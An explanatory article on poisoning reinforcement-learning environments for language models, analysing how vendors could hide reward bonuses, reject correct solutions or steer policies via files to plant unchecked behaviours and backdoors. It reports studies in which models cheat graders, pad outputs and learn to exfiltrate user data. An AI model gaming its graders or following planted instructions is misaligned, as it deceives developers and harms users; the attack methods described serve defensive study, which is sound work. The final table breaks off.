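# Poisoned reinforcement learning rewards that target behavior no verifier checks

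## Graders, rewards and poisoned training environments

Reward poisoning is an attack in which someone tampers with the scores used to train an AI model, so that the finished model does things its developer never wanted. Large language models are exposed to this attack because developers now train them heavily by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task, receives a score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When a program computes the reward, by running tests or comparing an answer with a known one, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Such a program can confirm that a piece of code works, but it seldom measures anything else about the code, such as which libraries it loads or how secure it is. An attacker who rewards one of those unmeasured features can change the model's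 habits without worsening its test results.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the approach. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. RLVR instead uses a program to check the model's output. This costs little and needs no human annotator, and many researchers assumed that the check would be hard to game.

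### One coding task from prompt to update

Suppose a developer wants the model to repair a small program that reads a file of customer orders and should return the total sales for each month. The prompt describes the fault, and the environment supplies the code repository, the tools for editing and running code, and a grader, which many papers call a verifier. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the environment business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe similar coding tasks, with a repository frozen at one point in its history, a failing test suite, and a grader that reruns the tests once the model has finished.

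Researchers call the model in training the policy, because mathematically it is a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. It samples from that distribution, so the same prompt yields different attempts. One complete attempt is a rollout. If the policy produces eight rollouts and three of them repair the program so that it passes every test, the grader gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0.

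Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, then updates the model by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The average reward in this group is 3/8, so the three successes are above average and the five failures are below. GRPO shifts the model's weights to make the text of the successes somewhat more probable and the text of the failures somewhat less probable. A rollout's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group average, after some rescaling. If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore want difficult tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees named a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

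The reward in this example is a single number for the whole rollout. If a successful rollout also sorts the orders first and loads a particular library, the update makes those choices more likely along with the repair. Over many groups, the effects on choices unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out, because those choices appear about as often in failed rollouts. The effect remains for any choice that regularly accompanies a higher reward. The algorithm does not record why a rollout scored well, and Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including mistakes.

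### Why developers buy environments

Developers need many such tasks and buy a large share of them. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that labs spend billions of dollars a year on environments and that outside vendors make every part: the software in which the model acts, the tasks, and the graders that decide what counts as success. Dagher cites an industry count in which four US companies hold more than 75% of this market. New firms can still enter it quickly. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) profiles a Paris company that turns licensed corporate emails, chats and project files into training environments for leading US labs. The company had three people in June 2026 and about 30 by December, when its chief executive said annualized revenue exceeded $100 million.

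Labs also build their own environments, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities confidential. But a vendor that already has experts under contract can staff a project sooner than a lab that has to hire them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, which gives labs a reason to accept environments that their competitors also use. An accidental or planted fault in a shared environment could then reach several models at once.

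A lab that buys an environment depends on the vendor's security as well as its honesty. In April 2026 Mercor, a supplier of training data whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. The intruders got in through LiteLLM, a compromised open-source library. In another case, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic conceded that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". These incidents involved stolen data and misused access rather than poisoned rewards, but they show that people outside a lab can get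 further into its training supply chain than the lab intended.

### Why one grader is not enough

Even an honest vendor ships graders that make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi found that graders both reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Checkers that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with the known one almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting or notation. Unit tests tend to accept wrong solutions instead. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed. Language models that act as judges also tend to accept wrong answers, and one produced 33.6% false positives on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

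A second grader can catch some of the first one's errors. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes reinforcement learning experiments in which the policy learned to pack its actions with strings of increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the language model that served as judge, and it approved failed attempts. The researchers stopped this by adding a separate check on style. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing each grader on a large number of odd inputs before training begins and studying the cases where strict and lenient versions of the grader disagree.

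Graders are redundant when two or more independently judge whether a rollout solved the task. In practice, they are only partly independent. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided only about two effective votes because they tended to make the same errors. Even when graders are unanimous, they have judged only whether the task was solved, so the outputs they all accept, called the acceptance set, can still differ in many other ways.

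### Reward hacking and poisoning

Most work on better graders targets reward hacking, which *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) defines as exploiting flaws in the reward function to score highly without fulfilling the underlying objective. For example, a policy asked to repair the sales program might delete the failing tests instead. Deshpande and colleagues list 54 categories of such behavior in coding alone, and the best language model they tested as a detector scored 63%. Exploitable graders are common. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) prompted three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the graders' code. The models found a way on 409 tasks, or 22%.

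Those flaws are accidental, and the policy encounters them by chance as it is trained to increase reward. Poison is a deliberate change to training data, tasks or rewards that someone makes to give the model a behavior the developer does not want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "data poisoning" for cases where an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In RLVR, the adversary may also be able to alter the scoring.

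The difference in origin affects detection. Reward hacking opens a gap between the reward and real performance, which a developer can look for by comparing graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model on medical and science questions with a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and having a reference panel of other models score the answers as well. The scores from GPT-4o-mini rose sharply, while the panel's improved much less and then leveled off. Poison that targets unchecked behavior need not produce such a gap. The rollout really does solve the task, with the unwanted feature added to the solution, so a more accurate judge of success would approve it too.

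Some cases mix poisoning with reward hacking. A vendor could plant a flaw in a grader and leave the policy to discover it. The vendor's intent makes this poisoning, but the resulting rollouts would look like ordinary reward hacking, and better graders of task success might well catch it.

Some poisons act all the time, while others act only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. Researchers call a behavior that depends on a trigger a backdoor. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) formally state the attacker's two aims. The model should do what the attacker chose when the trigger is present, and otherwise perform about as well as an unpoisoned model, so that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Language models trained by RLVR are vulnerable to this attack. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor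 with less than 2% poisoned training data and without modifying the grader.

### What the attacker controls

The obvious suspects for poisoning an environment are its vendor, one of the vendor's employees, or an intruder in the vendor's systems. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on worst-case attacks, adds insiders at the AI company and misaligned AI systems.

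An attacker at the vendor writes the tasks and their prompts, sets their difficulty, and chooses the files in the environment, including the repository, its documentation and the preinstalled libraries. The attacker also writes the grading code, and so controls the reward unless the developer replaces that code.

The developer controls everything else, including the starting model, the training algorithm and the mix of environments from different sources. It can read the code it bought, add its own graders, filter out suspicious tasks, and test the finished model before release. The attacker cannot directly change the model's weights or control the other environments, so the poison has to work through a fraction of the training.

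A cautious developer might discard the vendor's grading code and compute every reward itself. This removes the attacker's most direct tool, but research on other kinds of AI agents suggests that poisoning would still be possible. Rathbun and colleagues considered a supplier of simulators for robotics and video games who can't see or change the rewards because the customer calculates them separately. The supplier could still plant a backdoor by altering how the simulator responded to the agent's actions. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack through third-party agents that developers download for their own agent to practice against. The attack corrupted 3% of the data and reached a peak success rate above 90%. Both results count against the assumption that an attacker must control the reward, although they may not transfer to language models, whose tasks and graders are quite different.

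### What the attacker knows

How well a defense works depends on how much the attacker knows about it. At the lowest level of knowledge, the attacker knows nothing about the developer's checks and has to guess. At the middle level, the attacker knows the kinds of checks, such as hidden tests and a tool that scans code for security faults, but not which tests or which tool. At the highest level, the attacker knows the exact checks, can run them privately, and can revise the poison until it passes. An attacker who designs the poison around the defenses in this way is called adaptive.

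These levels correspond loosely to NIST's categories of black-box, gray-box and white-box attacks, which range from the attacker having little or no knowledge of the machine learning system to having full knowledge of it. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as white-box and explains that such strong assumptions are meant to test a system against the worst case.

Labs try to keep vendors near the bottom of these levels. Competition makes them reluctant to reveal where they want their models to improve, and Ooak's chief executive told Shao, "They share what we need to know." But vendors can still learn something about the checks from labs' requests. Dagher describes labs returning to vendors with gaps they have found and asking for better ways of grading. Attackers could steal the rest of the information. The Mercor breach may have exposed the training methods of several labs, and Meta suspended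 its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Forethought suggests that if attackers gain a large advantage from practicing against a company's audits, the company should restrict who knows the details of those audits.

Zeng and colleagues give a rough idea of how much knowledge can help an attacker, although their attackers were models trying to cheat a grader, not people poisoning one. They repaired the graders of 102 tasks and then set Claude Opus 5 to cheat them. It succeeded in 12.1% of attempts without hints and in 63.1% when it could see the graders' source code. With a list of publicly known exploits, which is closer to the middle level of knowledge, it succeeded in only 5.2%, probably because the repairs had made the list out of date. Partial knowledge can therefore mislead an attacker, but exact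 knowledge helped greatly, so testing a defense only against uninformed attackers is not a hard test.

### A task with two libraries

The program that totals monthly sales can read the order file with either of two libraries, A or B. Both return the same data, so the program passes every test with either one. A second grader, a language model that reads the code and judges whether it meets the request, also approves both versions. An untouched model picks B in 1% of its rollouts and A in the rest.

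Nothing is wrong with a program that uses B, so nobody wrote a check for B. But an attacker may want B in as much software as possible, perhaps because they sell a paid service that goes with it, or because they control its code and could add something harmful to a later version. The poison is meant to raise the 1%, either on all prompts or, in the backdoor version, only on prompts that contain a trigger.

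The attacker's knowledge of the developer's checks matters even in this small case. An attacker who knows nothing about them has to hope that nobody counts library choices. One who knows that the developer scans for security faults will make sure that B's current version looks clean. One who has the exact checks can test before delivery whether B triggers any of them.

Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model shows the attacker's behavior. The baseline for library B is 1%, because an unpoisoned model would show the behavior that often.

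## What agreement among graders leaves open

The choice between libraries A and B is an example of underspecification, a problem that researchers described before anyone trained language models with RLVR. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training process as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, the examples a developer sets aside for testing. These models may behave quite differently in use, and something other than the score determines which one the developer gets.

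### Equal scores, different behavior

D'Amour and colleagues give an example that involves no neural network. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A rate of 0.5 with a period of 4 days fits them as well as a rate of 0.35 with a period of 10 days, because both give 0.25. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, equally good fits predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The predicted peak depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

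They found the same thing in large networks when they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with the same data and code, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. If the only problem had been unsuitable training data, all 50 copies should have failed in much the same way.

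A third experiment comes closer to the library case, because the copies differed in a habit. The researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5%, but some copies relied much more than others on stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Nobody chose these differences, which came from the random seeds.

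Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, tried to measure how underspecified a task is. Among all the models that a given architecture can represent, they looked for the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data yet disagree with one another on data from elsewhere. The degree of underspecification is the share of all representable models that belong to this set. To estimate it, they trained several models together, with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features, and counted how many still fit the data. On questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers to most questions but relied on different parts of the picture. Such a count is best read as a minimum, since a longer search might find more models.

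### The acceptance set

In RLVR, the graders' verdicts take the place of the held-out score. Suppose a task has k graders and a rollout earns its reward only if all of them accept it. Write A₁(x) for the outputs that the first grader accepts on prompt x, A₂(x) for those that the second accepts, and so on. The acceptance set is the intersection

A(x) = A₁(x) ∩ A₂(x) ∩ … ∩ Aₖ(x).

Adding another grader either shrinks the set of outputs that every grader accepts or leaves it unchanged. Every output in the set earns the same reward, so the policy's average reward is the probability that its output is in the set.

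A policy might repair the sales program in 60% of its rollouts and use library B in 1% of those successes. Then 59.4% of all rollouts succeed with library A and 0.6% succeed with B. If the policy later succeeds equally often but splits its successes evenly between the libraries, 30% of rollouts succeed with each. Its use of B among successes has risen fiftyfold, but the average reward is still 0.6, so a developer watching the reward curve would see no change.

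*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes the acceptance set in this way, but divides it into right and wrong answers instead of libraries. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct.

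Nobody can tell from the training record that a grader has accepted wrong responses, even if the record includes every prompt, response and verdict along with the model's weights and gradients. The proof compares two situations with the same grader and the same starting model. In the first, every accepted response is right, and in the second, some are wrong. Training never uses this difference, so it produces the same record in both, and an alarm based on the record would go off equally often. Collecting more verdicts from the same grader doesn't change this.

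The library case is easier in one respect. A developer can see from the code in the record which library was used, but can't see from the record whether an accepted answer is right. The developer could therefore count libraries, but would have no reason to start based on the verdicts.

### Why more graders of the same kind do not help

Adding graders does not help distinguish two outputs that differ only in ways no grader checks. Each grader's verdict depends only on certain facts about an output, such as which tests it passes. If a program that uses A and a program that uses B match on all the facts that affect any grader's verdict, every grader must treat them alike. This holds for any number of graders and any way of combining their verdicts, whether by unanimity, majority or weighted average, because the combined result depends on the same facts. If the graders make random mistakes, the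 odds of a mistake are the same for both programs.

A language model judge that reads the whole program can see which library it uses, so the argument covers that judge only if the library doesn't affect its verdict. It shouldn't when the developer has asked the judge whether the program meets the request. An unintended bias against B would offer some protection, but an unintended bias toward B is just as possible.

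Suppose that three graders each miss 10% of wrong programs and that their misses are independent. All three will accept a wrong program with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or once in a thousand. A fourth grader would reduce this to once in ten thousand. But the program that uses B is right, so each grader should accept it, and no number of graders will detect a switch from A to B. If the graders also reject 5% of right programs at random, about 14% of right programs will get at least one rejection from the three graders, whether they use A or B, so the developer can't tell from a rejection which library a program uses.

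More accurate graders would not help either. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training in which a formal verifier checked the model's code against a mathematical specification. Some specifications included a helper function that already did what the task asked for, so the model could earn the full reward by returning that helper without working out the algorithm. The verifier was correct to pass this code because it satisfied the specification. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes failing a check, which is good evidence that an output is wrong, from passing, which shows only that the output has none of the failures checked for. This distinction applies to graders generally.

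### Correlated errors

Even for wrong programs, once in a thousand is too hopeful, because it assumes independent misses. The finding that nine language models provide only about two effective votes comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate to each other logically, compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators, and measured how strongly the models' errors coincided. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

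k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Using judges from different companies helped little, since the three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different families.

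If the same correlation applied to two code graders that each miss 10% of wrong programs, both would miss about 4.5% of wrong programs (0.1² + 0.391 × 0.1 × 0.9), compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, since Kohli studied classification and preference tasks, and the correlation may be different for code review.

Test suites also have shared gaps. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 unit tests written by four language models. The tests concentrated on normal inputs and expected behavior and tended to leave unusual values and error handling unchecked, a bias also known from human-written tests. A second suite from a second model may therefore test the same ordinary cases again. The overlap can be worse when a model writes tests after seeing the code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) describes how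 faults in generated code reappear in the tests generated from it, so that the code and its tests are wrong in the same way.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied this problem in software in 1986. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program without communicating, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 of these programs on a million random inputs and found that two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

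Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues took majority votes among three programs, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Both studies tested redundant programs, not redundant graders, but they suggest that extra graders would catch some wrong answers, though fewer than if their errors were independent.

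Learned reward models follow the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which D'Amour co-wrote, showed that reward models with similar scores on ordinary data could give very different rewards once a language model was trained against them. Combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, but some hacks survived because all the reward models made similar errors.

### What an extra grader has to measure

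An extra grader is useful when it can distinguish between outputs that the existing graders score alike. A short script that lists the libraries a program loads would separate A from B every time, which no number of ordinary test suites could do. A static analyzer, which looks for faults in code without running it, also provides information that tests miss. Another test suite adds information too if it covers new inputs, but it mostly helps detect incorrect programs.

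In the digit task, Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses for true correctness and used the resulting labels to correct the training updates. This worked because the labels recorded correctness, which the grader did not measure. The trained model was right 97.2% of the time on test prompts when every accepted response was labeled and 95.2% of the time when only a quarter were, compared with 2.2% for ordinary GRPO.

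Each new check covers only part of what the task leaves open, though. Suppose the sales task leaves 20 independent yes-or-no choices open, such as which library to load, whether to sort the orders first and whether to keep a log. The acceptance set then contains 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of the program. Five checks that each settle one choice would cut this to 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, but an attacker needs only one of the 15 remaining choices. Developers can also settle some choices in the task itself, such as by naming the required library.

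### Predicting what training will exploit

A developer who can't check everything would like to know which gaps matter most, but this is usually hard to study because researchers rarely have a perfect grader to compare with the flawed one. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has a perfect grader. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action, based on ten features such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features (recall) and for leaving out irrelevant ones (precision).

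The researchers then made flawed versions of this exact grader. An outcome-only version checked whether the explanation stated the right decision and ignored the reasons. A sufficiency version checked whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. A recall-only version checked whether the relevant features were present, without penalizing extra ones. Before training, the researchers ran each version on prepared explanations and measured its selection error, which is how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each version for 150 steps, while tracking the true score with the exact grader.

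| Grader used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Coarse (could not separate some related features) | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency grader could not penalize padding, because citing extra features never makes an explanation less sufficient, so the model learned to pad. In the first run, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and one late explanation cited eight features where three decided the case. The sufficiency grader gave the final model 0.940 on new cases, while the model's true score was 0.667. The explanations did not get longer in words, so a check on length would have missed the change. The recall-only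 grader could not penalize padding either, for a different reason, and training against it also produced padding.

Combining these flawed graders would not have solved the problem, because an explanation that states the right decision and cites every feature gets full marks from the outcome-only, sufficiency and recall-only graders. A precision check would distinguish it from a good explanation, because most of the features it cites are irrelevant. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend adding a precision term to rewards of this kind.

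The outcome-only grader is the closest match to unit tests in the library example. Its selection error was about one half because good and bad explanations usually both stated the right decision, which left it no basis for choosing between them. It did less damage than the sufficiency grader because training soon stalled, with every rollout in the group receiving the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps. But a stall is not always safe. In one replication run, the true score ended 0.094 below that of the exactly graded model while the outcome-only reward stayed near its maximum.

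Selection error therefore has to be interpreted alongside how often rollouts in a group receive different rewards and whether the grader tends to overrate or underrate explanations. In the original experiments, graders that overrated them did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the updates. The policy can learn to exploit overrating, whereas underrating mostly leaves good attempts unrewarded. In a supporting experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers made an arithmetic grader accept wrong answers that contained a particular word, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. The model did not exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

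The direction of these results is better established than their size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. The damage was positive every time and clearly larger than the statistical noise in seven cases, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the 0.218 of the original runs. They trained only small models on one narrow kind of task, and nobody was trying to poison the reward.

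The audit requires only the grader and a set of prepared outputs, so an attacker who has the grading code could run the audit too. The most useful result for the attacker would be two outputs that differ in the feature the attacker cares about but receive the same score as each other from every grader.

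## How a poisoned environment rewards unchecked behavior

As long as programs that use library B score no higher than those that use A, B's share stays near 1%. To raise it, the attacker has to make rollouts that use B score better on average. The vendor's score could include a small bonus for B, or the vendor's grader could reject some correct programs that use A. The task could be solvable only with B. Or the environment's files and tools could steer the policy toward using B and help it succeed when it does.

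### A bonus inside the vendor's score

A vendor's score may have several parts, such as points for passing tests, for speed and for tidy code, and an attacker can hide a small bonus for B among them. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass and one of them uses B. If each gets a reward of 1, every advantage is zero. If the program with B gets 1.02, the group average rises to 1.0025, which puts that program above average and the seven others below it. GRPO then makes B more likely, using a group that would otherwise have given no learning signal. How fast B spreads depends partly on the size of the bonus.

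Redundant graders would mark all eight programs correct, and the vendor's score would also show them as passing. To find the bonus, a developer would have to ask why some passing programs earn slightly more than others. Limiting the score to 0 or 1 would rule out such a bonus, because all passing programs would earn the same reward.

*Bait* (2026) shows that an environment's rewards can directly shape a model's behavior. The experiment used Tinker, a commercial training service where the customer's environment code supplies both the prompts and the rewards. The researchers used a reward model that favored harmful answers, and the trained model became significantly more harmful than the original. Anyone who read the highest-scoring answers would have noticed that reward, but a 2% bonus for using an ordinary library is much harder to spot.

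A small bonus can't induce every behavior. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when an attacker with a limited budget for changing rewards can make a learner adopt a chosen policy. Their result covers linear Markov decision processes, a simplified class of problems in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Attacks with small budgets fail on some of these problems, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defenses. The library case is probably not one of them, because the learner loses no task reward by switching to B, so the bonus has no loss to offset.

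### Rejecting correct solutions

An attacker can also favor B with a pass-or-fail score. Suppose the vendor's grader randomly rejects 20% of correct programs that use A and accepts every correct program that uses B. Correct programs then score 0.8 on average with A and 1 with B.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested an extreme version of this by training two small models, Qwen and OLMo, on decimal arithmetic with a grader that rejected any answer written in English, even a correct one. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have with an honest grader. OLMo kept using English and got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words. Rejection penalizes one behavior without specifying what should replace it, so a policy that loses reward for using library A might switch to some third library instead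 of B.

Independent graders can detect this kind of poison, because they accept programs that the vendor's grader rejects. But unpoisoned graders also reject correct answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. In another study in their survey, language models wrote tests to repair weak test suites, and 61.9% of the time the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. A developer who finds that a vendor's grader rejects a fifth of correct programs may therefore reasonably blame bad tests. If the grader is poisoned, all the correct programs it rejects use A, but the developer will see this only by sorting the rejections by library.

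The disagreement also fades as the attack succeeds. The grader wrongly rejects about 20% of all correct programs when 99% of them use A, but only 2% once 90% use B. The grader would therefore seem to have improved if it were audited late in training. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their rate of wrong rejections started near 100% and dropped quickly once the models had learned to avoid them.

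### Tasks that only the unwanted behavior solves

The attacker may not need a dishonest grader. If the order file is in a format that only B can read, programs that use A will not work, and every grader will fail them, including any that the developer wrote. But the task itself must require B. If only the vendor's tests require it, the developer's own tests will pass programs that use A and expose the discrepancy. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor with tasks of this kind, which the policy could pass only by also answering a harmful request.

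A behavior that starts out rare is hard to teach this way. If the policy uses B in 1% of rollouts and 60% of those succeed, only about a third of groups of 64 rollouts will contain a success. Many such tasks would miss the minimum pass rates that labs ask for. The vendor could mention B in the prompt, but this would make the requirement easier for a reviewer to notice. The requirement might not arouse suspicion, since many real repositories depend on one particular library. The attacker also needs the policy to use B on tasks where A would work equally well, but the policy could instead learn to use B only where the task requires it.

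An environment can also create the requirement through how it responds to the policy. In Daze, a simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker chooses a trigger and a target action, and the simulator shows the trigger on a small share of time steps. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never appeared. Otherwise, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for the next few steps. The agent then tends to do badly, and the customer's own reward code correctly records the poor result.

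The proof that Daze works depends on one main assumption, that acting at random is never the best policy. Under that assumption, any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator must take the target action whenever the trigger appears. It must also be optimal in the original task, so the backdoor does not reduce performance in normal use.

In three simulated robotics tasks, with the trigger on 1% of steps, Daze reached attack success rates of 92.4 to 98.5%, and the agents' ordinary scores stayed close to those of unpoisoned agents. Two earlier attacks could read and change the rewards, which Daze could not, but they reached at most 65.5% on those tasks. On Atari games, they did about as well as Daze. Daze's backdoor also worked on physical robots.

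Checking the rewards would not reveal Daze, since each reward matches what happened in the simulator. The interference also resembles the random disturbances that engineers often add to make robots more robust. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect. A coding environment could imitate Daze with tools that fail more often for programs that use A, but the Daze experiments don't show whether this would work on a language model.

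### Files and tools that lead the policy to the behavior

An environment can also favor B while leaving the task solvable with either library. The documentation might recommend B, and the existing code might already load it. A policy that follows these cues will write a program that uses B and legitimately passes.

The files have to make B more successful as well as more common. If programs that use B pass honestly but no more often than the others, the effects on the choice of library will cancel out. Suppose the documentation steers half the rollouts to B and includes a working example, so that 80% of the programs that use B pass, compared with 50% of those that use A. The average reward is then 0.65, and rollouts with B score 0.15 above it on average, while rollouts with A score 0.15 below. Redundant graders would reach the same verdicts, because B really is easier to use in this repository.

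Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed that unchecked behavior can spread even when the tests are honest. They studied decentralized training, in which several participants write rollouts, share them, and each train a model on the whole collection. One participant in four was malicious and contributed working programs that loaded a library the attacker might own. The honest participants scored all the programs with honest tests. Within 100 rounds, the attack success rate in the honest participants' models exceeded 50%. In a similar attack on mathematics problems, an irrelevant phrase spread to nearly all their models' solutions in about 40 rounds. The library and the phrase spread because the attacker had added them to good solutions, which tended to score above average.

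A vendor usually can't submit rollouts itself and has to get the policy to write poisoned ones, so its attack is less certain to work. But one of the defenses that Blagoev and colleagues found effective would no longer help. They filtered out poisoned rollouts by checking whether the shared model was likely to have written them, and a rollout that the policy wrote after reading misleading documentation would pass.

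*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the contents of an environment can plant a lasting behavior, though it used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning. In its setup, a developer has a capable "teacher" agent carry out tasks, records what it does, and trains a smaller model to imitate the recordings. The attacker controls only a web page or the output of a tool, and hides instructions there that make the teacher send private user data to an outside server.

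The tests used τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Poisoned recordings made up 5% of the training data for τ-Bench and 2.3% for WebArena.

| Benchmark | Data leaks before training | Data leaks after training | Tasks solved before training | Tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 17% | 100% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| WebArena | 41% | 91.7% | 0.6% | 16.3% |

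The leak rates come from tests in which the attacker's hidden text appeared again, so training had made the model far more likely to obey that text, not to leak data everywhere. The WebArena recordings had also passed two rounds of filtering by language models, including a check that they made sense. Four safety models then screened the recordings, and the best one flagged 69.3% of the poisoned ones. Removing those would have left 372 poisoned recordings, and in a related experiment 225 were enough to produce some successful attacks.

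Supervised training imitates everything in a recording, so the leak didn't have to improve the teacher's score. GRPO would reinforce the leak only if rollouts with it scored better than rollouts without it. Boisvert and colleagues used GRPO in one experiment to see whether it would remove a backdoor that supervised training had planted. They trained the poisoned model on 200 clean tasks and rewarded it for completing each one. Its task success rose from 35.4% to about 45%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so training had no chance to penalize the leak. This is evidence that unpoisoned rewards can leave a backdoor in place, but it doesn't show that a poisoned environment could have planted the backdoor through GRPO.

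### Cross-checking and replacing the vendor's score

A developer with graders it trusts can train the policy on the vendor's score and check that score against those of the trusted graders. Alternatively, it can train the policy on the trusted graders' scores instead of the vendor's.

| How the environment favors B | What a cross-check finds | Does replacement stop it? |
|---|---|---|
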